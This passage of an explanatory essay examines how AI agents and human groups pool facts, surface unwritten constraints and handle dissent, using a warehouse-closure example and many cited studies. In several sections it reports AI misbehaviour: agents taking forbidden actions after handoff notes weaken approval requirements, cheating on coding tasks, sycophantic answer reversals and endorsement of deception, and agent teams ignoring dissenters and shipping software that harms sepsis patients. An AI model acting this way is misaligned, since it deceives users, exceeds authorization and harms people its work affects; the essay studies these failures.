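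More capable models were not reliably better at pooling. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, but this was still 31 points below its score when given all the facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did well alone, but in groups they hardly outperformed the smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini. These models all date from 2025. The models of late 2026 are much stronger and may pool facts better, but HiddenBench gives no reason to assume this based on their general ability.

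More discussion didn't solve the problem either. In tests on three tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 23% of the time after 15 rounds of discussion and 13% after 20. Telling the agents to share all their information raised accuracy to 47%. In another test, discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three agents but by less than one point in groups of seven. These last two figures are each based on only a handful of tasks.

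Li and colleagues then changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks to find out where the groups went wrong:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, for two rounds, then weighs the evidence and votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
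| Each agent discloses all its facts in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

So the models could combine the facts once they had them. They failed because they agreed on the option the shared facts favored before any of them asked what other facts there were. By contrast, the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment read all the facts and still chose wrongly.

A company could require full disclosure from its managers' agents, but the rule would be harder to follow than in HiddenBench, where each agent holds only a few sentences. A manager's files may contain thousands of facts, and the agent would have to judge which of them bear on the closure.

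A more selective approach is to decide at each turn who should speak and what to ask them for. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that does this for groups of language models. It tracks how much the agents disagree, how much they repeat themselves and whether the last message added anything new. To get more evidence, it calls on the agent that has spoken least. To challenge the leading answer, it calls on the agent whose view differs most from the group's. With 12 models on tasks like those in HiddenBench, this produced better decisions than a fixed speaking order or free discussion.

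A chairperson could copy the rule of calling on whoever has spoken least, but the full method would not work on people, because the controller tries out its possible next moves from the same point in the conversation and keeps only one. A chairperson who asks the transport manager a question to see how the meeting reacts can't then return the meeting to where it was and try something else.

### A model that runs the meeting

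An executive could also keep the meeting and have the AI run it. Two recent experiments tested this with people doing hidden-profile tasks, with different results. In both, the model had none of the facts and could only steer the discussion.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw one message encouraging them to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. The model posted to the chat every 90 seconds. It kept track of the pros and cons and called on people who had said little.

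Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups with no facilitator. But their decisions were no better. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of those with no facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

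Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group would have chosen by simply counting the good and bad points its members mentioned. The best city would have won in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of those with no facilitator, so the additional facts rarely changed which city the evidence favored. Many groups that mentioned enough evidence to favor the best city still chose another. Everyone had started with information that favored the same inferior city, and what people said about that city was more closely related to the final choice than what they said about the best one.

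The later experiment had a better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty job. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat and intervened only when it judged it would help. It could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others it wrote to each member privately. Either way, all three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups, compared with 32.6% of those without a facilitator.

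Better pooling explains at most part of the improvement in decisions. Each group held six private facts about the best candidate. On average, groups with no facilitator mentioned 1.7 of them, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Groups whose members got private messages mentioned 1.9, which is not a reliable increase over having no facilitator, yet their decisions improved as much as those of groups with a shared facilitator.

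Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its members were unanimous, and promised them a bonus for agreeing on the right candidate. Groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to agree on a candidate, so some of the gain may come from groups in which two of the three members would have been right without any help. A chief who makes the final decision alone gains less from winning over the third person than from learning a new fact.

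The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why only one improved decisions. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups and better-timed messages, and they told participants to identify the best candidate by counting "exceptional" ratings. Their task was also easier because each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups began with a disagreement to resolve. The three managers in the warehouse case all begin in favor of closing North, much like the groups that Alsobay and colleagues studied, so a facilitator that only drew out a few more facts might not change their minds.

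The HiddenBench results suggest another division of work, which neither experiment tried. Each manager could list what they know about the two buildings before any discussion, and the agent could combine the lists and show the chief the count of six against four. The managers would still have to supply the facts, and the chief would still have to decide whether a lost customer should count the same as an old roof.

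## Constraints that nobody wrote down

If the managers list what they know about the two buildings, the agent learns only what they can recall and are willing to state. Tacit constraints, the unwritten limits on a plan, may never reach the list. People leave such limits out for different reasons, and the reason affects what would bring the limit to light. Suppose South has these four:

| Why nobody mentions it | Example at South |
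|---|---|
| It seems too obvious to state | The dock takes no deliveries on the first Monday of the month, because everyone is counting stock |
| People notice it only when a plan breaks it | The yard can handle six trucks an hour, but no more than four have ever come |
| It is part of a skill | Mixed pallets need the night shift's loaders, who can feel when a stack is about to tip |
| Saying it is risky | The night shift reaches its recorded loading rate by skipping a safety check |

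Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system must do, has long dealt with this problem. *Unknown Knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) describes knowledge that a customer has but doesn't share with the analyst. The customer may hold it back deliberately for some advantage, fail to see its value, be unable to put it into words, or not realize they have it. The four limits at South divide in nearly the same way, except that the night shift keeps quiet to avoid punishment rather than to gain an advantage.

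*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) uses terms from a framework by Gervasi and others that distinguish these cases more exactly. Information is accessible to people who can use it in reasoning or acting, expressible if they can put it into words, and articulated once they have said it. The stock count is accessible and expressible, but the foreman hasn't articulated it. The same is true of the skipped check, although that silence is deliberate. The loaders can use their sense of balance but can express only part of it. The truck limit isn't accessible to the foreman until something makes them imagine a busier yard.

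### Polanyi and Hayek

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a face from thousands without being able to say how. He also described a police method in which witnesses choose noses and mouths from a collection of pictures to build a likeness. The witnesses still couldn't explain how they matched the features, but once they saw the options, they could recognize features they couldn't have described.

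In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a ship sailing half empty. Statistics omit this knowledge because they combine things that differ in location or quality. The planner must therefore leave some decisions to the "man on the spot", or make them with that person's active cooperation.

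Hayek's shipper could say which ship is half empty, so much of this knowledge goes unstated only because nobody at the center has asked. His point about statistics also applies less well to an AI agent, which can read the individual messages as well as the totals. But he was writing about whole economies, where distant buyers learn from a rising price that something has become scarce, whereas no price rises inside the company when South's yard fills up.

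### The foreman reads the schedule

Suppose the agent asks the foreman, "What limits should the plan respect at South?" The foreman mentions the two short bays and a shortage of forklifts, but not the number of trucks, which has never been a problem.

The agent then sends a draft schedule with nine trucks arriving between seven and eight in the morning. The foreman pictures the trucks in the yard. Each has to turn before it can back up to a bay, only one can turn at a time, and turning takes about ten minutes. The yard can therefore handle six trucks an hour, and three will still be waiting at eight. Only one of those will fit inside the gate, so the other two will stand on the road and block the fire station next door.

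Meetings bring out tacit constraints in the same way. Someone makes a concrete proposal, and a person who would have to carry it out imagines doing so and objects if something goes wrong. Given the schedule, the foreman only has to picture one morning in the yard, whereas an open question would mean searching through everything they know about South.

The draft has to contain the right detail. If it had said only "45 trucks a day", the foreman might have approved it. The draft also has to reach the right person, since the chief could study the same schedule for an hour without thinking about how a truck turns. One round may not be enough, because after the agent moves three trucks to the afternoon, the foreman may notice that the afternoon shift has nobody to unload them.

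### A draft or an open question

Ferrari and colleagues give an example of how a mistake can bring out a missing fact. They held 34 interviews in which customers described software they wanted. One customer, an art historian, wanted a system to help match paintings to artists but didn't mention that many of the relevant pictures existed only on paper. The analyst asked whether they were in .jpg or .tiff format, and the customer replied that there was no digital archive. The question revealed the analyst's wrong assumption, so the customer could correct it.

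This is an anecdote, and Ferrari and colleagues don't present their interviews as a test. They also describe how the same process can fail when the analyst's misunderstanding fits everything else the customer has said, so neither of them notices it. The agent could likewise make a wrong assumption about South that never appears in the draft.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers from a situation closer to the warehouse. Its benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, while an "operator" knows facts that are in neither, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. The agent can ask questions, submit a plan and, if the operator rejects it, revise it up to twice.

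In one part of the study, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 32.9% of sessions and its final plan in 7.6%, so showing people a draft and letting them reject it helped a great deal. But 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. If a foreman replies only "this won't work," for example, the agent has to guess why.

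Unlike the foreman, these participants had the hidden facts in written notes, and software checked each plan for them. The study therefore shows how well an agent repairs a plan after a rejection, not how often people spot the problem themselves. It also can't show that a draft works better than an open question, because the rules barred participants from answering questions like "any other constraints?"

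Some evidence suggests that unstructured conversation misses things. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) tested AI systems that interview people about the software they want. On unstated requirements about style, systems that conversed freely scored below 0.01, while one that followed a structured guide scored 0.55. A checklist from earlier warehouse closures might similarly remind the foreman to mention the stock count, but it would be less likely to include a problem peculiar to South's yard.

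Showing a draft too early can lead to a worse decision. Groups with a hidden profile did better when they exchanged facts before stating preferences, and managers who see a draft that closes North can infer what the chief prefers. The agent could avoid this by asking each manager what they know before sending the schedule.

A draft also helps less with the other two limits. Loaders reading a page of shift assignments may not realize that temporary staff will drop pallets, but a trial shift would show it. Requirements engineers often watch people at work for this reason. Gacitua, Ma and colleagues note in *Making Tacit Requirements Explicit*, however, that techniques for exposing tacit knowledge are far from universal. As for the safety check, the night shift can't object to the planned loading rate without admitting how it reaches the present one.

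### Whether agents notice that something is missing

The agent wouldn't have to rely on the foreman's objection if it realized it knew too little about the yard. In 2025, language models were poor at this even on simple problems. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave reasoning models math problems with a premise or the goal removed. The models mostly tried to solve them anyway, and asked for the missing information only about half the time even when the prompt explicitly encouraged them to. When they did ask, their questions were usually accurate.

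An agent can sometimes find an unstated constraint by exploring its environment. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 simulated scenarios where this was possible. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them.

Missing constraints seem especially hard to notice. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and removed different kinds of information from the instructions. They ran five models with four different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of the tasks and kept to the constraints 98.7% of the time. When the researchers removed something, the results were:

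| What was missing | Agent asked for clarification | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| The constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal usually gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can finish a job while breaking a constraint it doesn't know about. In the warehouse case, if the chief forgot to say which building to close, the agent would probably ask, but it could write a complete schedule without knowing about the trucks.

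Huang and colleagues graded the agents against hidden rules, deliberately provided tools that would break those rules, and left clarification requests unanswered, so the 4.7% is not an estimate of how often agents break unstated rules at work. But the low rate of asking doesn't depend on what happened afterwards.

Newer models ask clarifying questions more often, but not always about the right things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. On one set of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across the whole test, only 24% of the models' questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated.

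Tang and colleagues measured this problem more precisely by pairing facts that would change the best plan with similar facts that would not. For example, one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline might affect the plan, while another's 10:40 deadline would not. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar ones that didn't. On a set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

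The four models were weaker at asking for hidden facts than at planning. When they had to ask for those facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start.

### Rules that weaken when agents pass them on

Even after the foreman has explained the truck limit, the agents may lose it. Suppose the foreman tells one agent, "No more than six trucks an hour until the council approves a waiting area." That agent writes a summary for a second agent, which books the trucks. If the summary reads "South would prefer to spread out arrivals", the second agent may book nine an hour.

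In August 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues studied this kind of loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. Each of their 1,296 main trials involved an office task with an unmet condition, such as sending a document to a vendor before the security team had approved it. A reviewing agent read everything and correctly identified the condition. A model then wrote a handoff note, and an executing agent decided what to do based on the note, without seeing the full policy.

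When the researchers passed the condition on directly, it always remained a requirement, and the executing agent never took the forbidden action. In other trials, they had the model write the note in ways that might weaken the condition. When the note left the unresolved approval to the next agent, the condition stopped working as a requirement in 76.7% of trials, and the executing agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. After several rounds of summarizing, the condition stopped working as a requirement in 97.2% of trials, though the agent took the forbidden action in 31.9%. Often the note still mentioned the approval but called it a formality or something to check later.

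Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoff notes, nearly all of them weakened. A full statement of the condition had four parts: that the agent must stop, what it is waiting for, who can resolve it, and what it may do in the meantime.

| What the executing agent received | Recognized that it had to stop | Took the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| The original note | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| The note with all four parts restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
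| The note with everything restored except the instruction to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| The original note and a prompt to check authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The prompt to check authorization prevented nearly all the forbidden actions without improving the note. That might protect the company once, but the next agent to read the note would have the same problem. A better note about South would say: "Do not book more than six trucks an hour. This applies until the council approves the waiting area. The transport manager can confirm approval. Until then, move extra trucks to the afternoon."

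The tasks were artificial, and the researchers chose ways of writing the notes that they expected to cause trouble. They also told the executing agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats. Sun and colleagues therefore show how a rule can lose its force and how to restore it, but their percentages don't predict how often this happens in a company.

A single agent can also lose a rule in its own summaries. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software periodically replaces the history with a summary that the model writes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested this on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the model had instructions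 to keep constraints. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51. Both models are several generations old.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. The next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. It lost 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The difference makes sense because an agent can often see from its files what it has been building, while an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. The foreman's limit is this kind of instruction, so the agent should save it in the plan and reread it before booking trucks.

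Salle and colleagues didn't find that losing the rules caused cheating. In their programming tests, the cheating began before the first summary.

### Learning the limits from records

An agent that can read the company's messages, truck logs and camera recordings might learn unwritten constraints without being told. This would work well for the monthly stock count, because three years of logs would clearly show no deliveries on the first Monday of any month, and the agent could ask the foreman whether that is a rule.

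The truck limit is harder to work out, because the logs show that South can handle four trucks an hour but not whether it can handle nine. Hayek wrote that "economic problems arise always and only in consequence of change", and the change here is the closure of North, which creates the extra traffic. The agent could still find the limit by timing trucks in the yard recordings and calculating how many can turn in an hour. But it would have a reason to do this only if it already suspected that turning space matters.

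Even thorough notes can omit the source of a requirement. *Identifying tacit knowledge-based requirements* describes a tool that traces software requirements back to interview transcripts and reports on people at work. Typically, some requirements have no clear source in these records, although the people concerned insist they are necessary.

Skill may leave more usable evidence than Polanyi's argument suggests. Computers learn to recognize faces from many examples, although nobody has written down all the rules. With enough recordings, an AI system might likewise learn to predict which pallets will tip. A planning agent only has to detect that the plan depends on these loaders. Damage reports could show this if temporary staff had worked the night shift before, but if the same crew has always done the job, the agent has nothing to compare them with.

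The skipped safety check is the limit that people have most reason to keep out of the records. The night shift may sign the check sheet every time, even when it skips the check. The agent could still flag the discrepancy if a check takes five minutes and the log shows only two minutes between loads. But workers who know that the chief's agent reads the logs may start entering more plausible times. If the agent bases its schedule on the recorded loading rate, the night shift can meet that schedule only by continuing to skip the check.

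## Dissent: believed, assigned and simulated

Dissent is disagreement with the proposal itself. A person can tell the agent every limit on a plan without dissenting. The foreman who explains that South's yard takes six trucks an hour may still think that closing North is a good idea. Dissent is authentic if the person believes it, as when the transport manager has come to think the company should keep North and tells the chief so. It is assigned if someone plays it as a role, as when the chief asks the finance manager, who likes the plan, to spend an hour attacking it. It is simulated if a model generates it, as when the chief tells the planning agent to write the best case for keeping North.

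An objection of any kind might bring out a fact, or make other people think more widely even if it is wrong. The chief might also learn from it how strongly somebody opposes the plan, which matters if that person has to carry it out.

### Groups that start out disagreeing

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found evidence in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that even a mistaken objection can help. They asked students to choose among four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. In this task, called a hidden profile, all the facts together clearly favored one candidate, but the share each student received made the other three look better.

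The students then privately named their favorites, and the researchers used these answers to form groups of three. That let them compare groups that agreed from the start with groups that did not:

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
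| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

In the second row, every member argued for one wrong candidate or against another, yet a quarter of the groups chose a candidate whom no member had favored. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 54% for groups that agreed, and some of the additional facts were about the best candidate. In one group that agreed, the members stated their preferences, found that they were the same, and chose without mentioning any facts.

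The difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant by the usual test, so the true effect of mistaken dissent could be much smaller or larger. The effect of having one member who favored the best candidate is clearer. If those groups had chosen in proportion to their members' first preferences, a third of them would have picked the best candidate. The member who favored that candidate had no more information than the other two, but gave the group a reason to keep discussing the choice.

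Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and did not find it. Their groups did no better when members received facts that favored rival candidates (12% chose correctly, compared with 24% when the facts favored one candidate). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment produced too little real disagreement, because at most 15 of 57 groups had the preferences their facts were supposed to create.

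Groups that disagreed also talked for longer, about 26 minutes compared with about 15 for groups that agreed. The chief might gladly accept 11 more minutes, but in a company the same proportional increase could turn a two-week discussion into one of more than three weeks.

### Asking someone to disagree

If everybody at the meeting favors closing North, the chief can't order anyone to believe otherwise, but can ask someone to argue the other side. Researchers have mostly studied two ways to do this. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticizes the plan, perhaps by attacking the forecast gain of $4 million, but doesn't have to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the opposing side works out a rival plan, such as closing South, from opposite assumptions.

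In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with discussion aimed at consensus, using groups of MBA students working on a business case. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was the best at bringing out sound assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their own decision.

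Later work by some of the same researchers supported the result on quality. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same advantage among middle managers. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offered an explanation. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better recommendations than their average member did alone, and consensus groups did not.

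Other experiments found no benefit. *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies* reports no significant difference between the three approaches in decision quality, the amount of conflict or members' commitment. But with 72 undergraduates in only 12 groups, it could have detected only a very large effect. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* is more relevant to an executive who works through chat. It found that online groups made equally effective decisions with dialectical inquiry and with consensus.

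Dissent does not consistently reduce cohesion either. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers who played a business game were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with devil's advocacy or consensus.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favored devil's advocacy. Fjermestad also notes that leaders were clearly involved in the case and field studies but missing from the experiments. Their absence is a serious gap for the warehouse case, because a student who criticizes three classmates risks less than a manager who criticizes the chief's plan.

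### Playing the critic and meaning it

These comparisons show that assigned dissent can be better than none. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a minority that believed its view with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first kind agreed with the assigned position, knew that the second disagreed with it, and did not know what the third thought. People who faced the authentic minority came up with more and better solutions than people who faced any of the devil's advocates.

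The first kind of devil's advocate argued for a position they were known to believe and still had less effect. So the role itself seems to weaken the argument even when the critic is sincere, perhaps because listeners know the critic would have had to object anyway. In an earlier study that Nemeth and colleagues describe, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for their original view. The finance manager's hour of criticism could likewise leave the chief with better arguments for closing North and no new doubts.

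An assigned critic may work best in a group that already disagrees. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. Escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action, fell when group members had different preferences and the group also had a devil's advocate. If the transport manager already has doubts, a formal round of criticism might make it easier to voice them.

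### Why a person who disagrees looks harder

Disagreement can also affect how hard someone looks for new facts. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) presents a mathematical model of an adviser and a decision maker who want the same thing but start with different beliefs.

Suppose the chief and the transport manager both want the plan to allow the right number of weeks for the move. The chief expects it to take 12 weeks and the manager expects 16. Both lose if the plan is wrong, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The manager can run a trial by moving one aisle of stock, but this takes effort that the chief can't observe or reward, and it may produce no usable result.

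If the trial produces no result, the chief will plan for 12 weeks. If it does, the chief and the manager will each revise their estimate, in this example by giving the trial and their original belief equal weight. The manager expects the trial to point to 16 weeks, which would move the chief to 14. The gap between the plan and what the manager thinks is right would fall from four weeks to two, and the manager's loss from that gap from 16 to 4.

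An adviser who also expected 12 weeks would not expect the trial to change the plan on average. That adviser would gain only from being more certain. In general, if the chief is sure to see the result, the adviser's expected gain from evidence is

(V₀ − V₁) + μ² − [(1 − ρ)μ]²

Here V₀ and V₁ measure the uncertainty before and after the evidence, μ is the initial difference between the two beliefs, and ρ is the weight that both people give the evidence. The first part is the same for every adviser. The rest is the incentive to persuade, which is 12 for the transport manager and zero for someone who already agrees with the chief.

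The same disagreement gives the manager a reason to hide some results. In the model, the manager can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Suppose the trial points to 10 weeks. The chief would plan for 11, while the manager, who still gives half the weight to 16, would prefer 13. If the manager says the trial produced nothing, the chief will plan for close to 12, which the manager prefers to 11.

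The chief knows this, so when the manager reports no result, the chief allows for the possibility that the manager is hiding one that favors a faster move, and plans for slightly less than 12 weeks. This makes reporting nothing worse for the manager and gives the manager a second reason to look for evidence worth showing. Che and Kartik call this motive "avoiding prejudice."

The decision maker must therefore weigh an adviser's effort against the adviser's openness. Che and Kartik prove that the best adviser always disagrees at least slightly, because when the difference of opinion is very small, the extra effort it prompts is worth more than the information the adviser hides. They do not show that a larger difference is always better.

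The incentive to persuade comes from a difference in beliefs and disappears if the two people differ only in what they want. A foreman who agrees that the move will take 12 weeks but wants 16 to avoid overtime has no reason to expect the trial to help. The chief should therefore care whether someone objects because they think the plan will fail or because they would dislike it even if it worked.

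### What an agent would have to gain

A planning agent that takes its estimates from the chief's files and instructions will tend to start with the chief's view. In the model, it would be like the adviser who also expects 12 weeks and has nothing to gain from persuading anyone.

But the model assumes that the decision maker can't reward effort or evidence, whereas a developer can. For example, a developer could train the agent on plans that contain a fatal mistake, place evidence of the mistake somewhere in the records, and reward the agent for finding and reporting it. The agent might then search as hard as the transport manager. It would also have less reason to hide a trial result that favored the chief, because the developer could reward it equally for evidence on either side.

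During training, an agent rewarded for changing people's minds might learn to raise impressive but trivial objections, and one rewarded for user approval might learn to stop objecting. Training also can't replace the manager's reason for suspecting that the move will take 16 weeks, which may be unrecorded experience of an earlier move.

Che and Kartik also conclude that an adviser who is allowed to make the decision puts less effort into finding evidence, because there is no longer anyone to persuade. They call this complacency. An AI agent may not respond to authority in the same way, since its effort depends on its training and instructions. But a chief who approves every plan without questions gives neither a person nor an agent any reason to gather evidence that would survive questioning.

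### Agents that agree too easily

Training has often pushed models toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when that makes the model's answers less accurate or its advice worse. In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenge in about 58% of cases. Most of these changes were improvements, but in about 15% of all cases the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

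Planning questions often have no agreed right answer, so a second measurement from 2025 is closer to the warehouse case. Myra Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 models and ordinary people responded to accounts of someone's actions. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. People who received flattering answers rated them higher and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer that trains on user ratings may reward flattery without intending to.

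Both studies tested older models, so the rates they found may not apply to an agent in late 2026. Either way, the chief can reduce the risk by not revealing a preference. For example, "Compare closing North with closing South" gives the agent less to agree with than "Check my plan to close North."

### Models as devil's advocates

The chief could also tell an agent to object. In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested a language model as a devil's advocate in groups of people making decisions with a recommendation from another AI system. Arguing against that recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on the system. The devil's advocate usually didn't make the work feel much harder, and people thought more highly of a version that could reply to them than of one that couldn't.

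Newer experiments have combined criticism with other kinds of help. The GPT-5 facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested could argue against an early agreement, but it also helped in other ways, so its arguments may not be why decisions improved. The same applies to Li and colleagues' procedure, which had agents share facts as well as raise doubts.

A model has some practical advantages over the finance manager as an assigned critic. It can criticize a draft in a minute, before the chief has shown it to anyone, and it doesn't have to work with the chief afterwards. Its criticism may therefore harm cohesion less than a colleague's would. It can also bring in facts from any record it can open. But it may not make people think as widely as an authentic dissenter does. Nemeth and colleagues found that human critics had less effect when they were playing a role, and everyone knows that a model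 told to object is playing one.

### Simulated meetings that end in agreement

Instead of a single critic, the chief might create one agent for each manager and let the agents argue. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested how closely such a discussion resembles a human one. The task was a well-known logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao took records of 100 human groups and created an agent for each participant. Each agent started with the answer its human counterpart had given before the discussion, even if it was wrong.

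The agents reached full agreement far more often than the people. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended with everyone giving the same answer, compared with 85.2% for the agents when the model ran in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, because many people in the other groups had never posted a message. The planned comparison of all 100 groups showed a larger gap, partly because silent people made full agreement less likely.

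The agents' agreement was also a poor sign that they were right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's usual letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the groups in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7% of the time, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In chat mode, much of the agreement on the original puzzle came from agents seeing one another's messages. Groups fully agreed 87.0% of the time when the agents could read the messages and 31.0% when they couldn't.

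Shao mainly tested one model, though a small model from another developer also agreed more often than the human groups did. A single logic puzzle can't establish how agents would discuss a warehouse. Still, the result gives the chief a reason not to assume that the real managers would agree because the simulated ones did. The transport manager's agent might oppose the closure at first and give way after two messages, even though the real manager would keep opposing it.

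### Agents as critics of one another

Agents can also check each other's work without pretending to be particular people. A team of agents might seem safer than one, since any member could object to a bad idea. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants, for example to a bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, they built software.

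With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, scored a sample of the consulting proposals for ethics from 0 to 1. Teams averaged 0.38 and single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the difference the automated grader found.

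Some agents in the teams objected, but their dissent had no effect, as can happen in a company. Other agents ignored their emails and then left them out of later messages, so the final proposal went ahead without them. In a software team, one agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and a second agent approved it even though its own design was more balanced.

The gap depended on the model and the task. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in one software task but stayed the same in the other software task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams.

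Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause and a remedy in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026). In their main test, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

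Teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the model did alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. But on a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its performance on another task would have predicted how its teams behaved.

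Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it once they noticed. The table gives the results for all five models. Its last column shows how much of each gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it.

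| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a safety lead and a safety document | 32 points | 62% |

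The safety lead was one coding agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager agent wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and the document seems to have helped in a different way, by making each agent more cautious about its own part. Only the combination of the lead and the document worked reliably. The combination also helped on the news task, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

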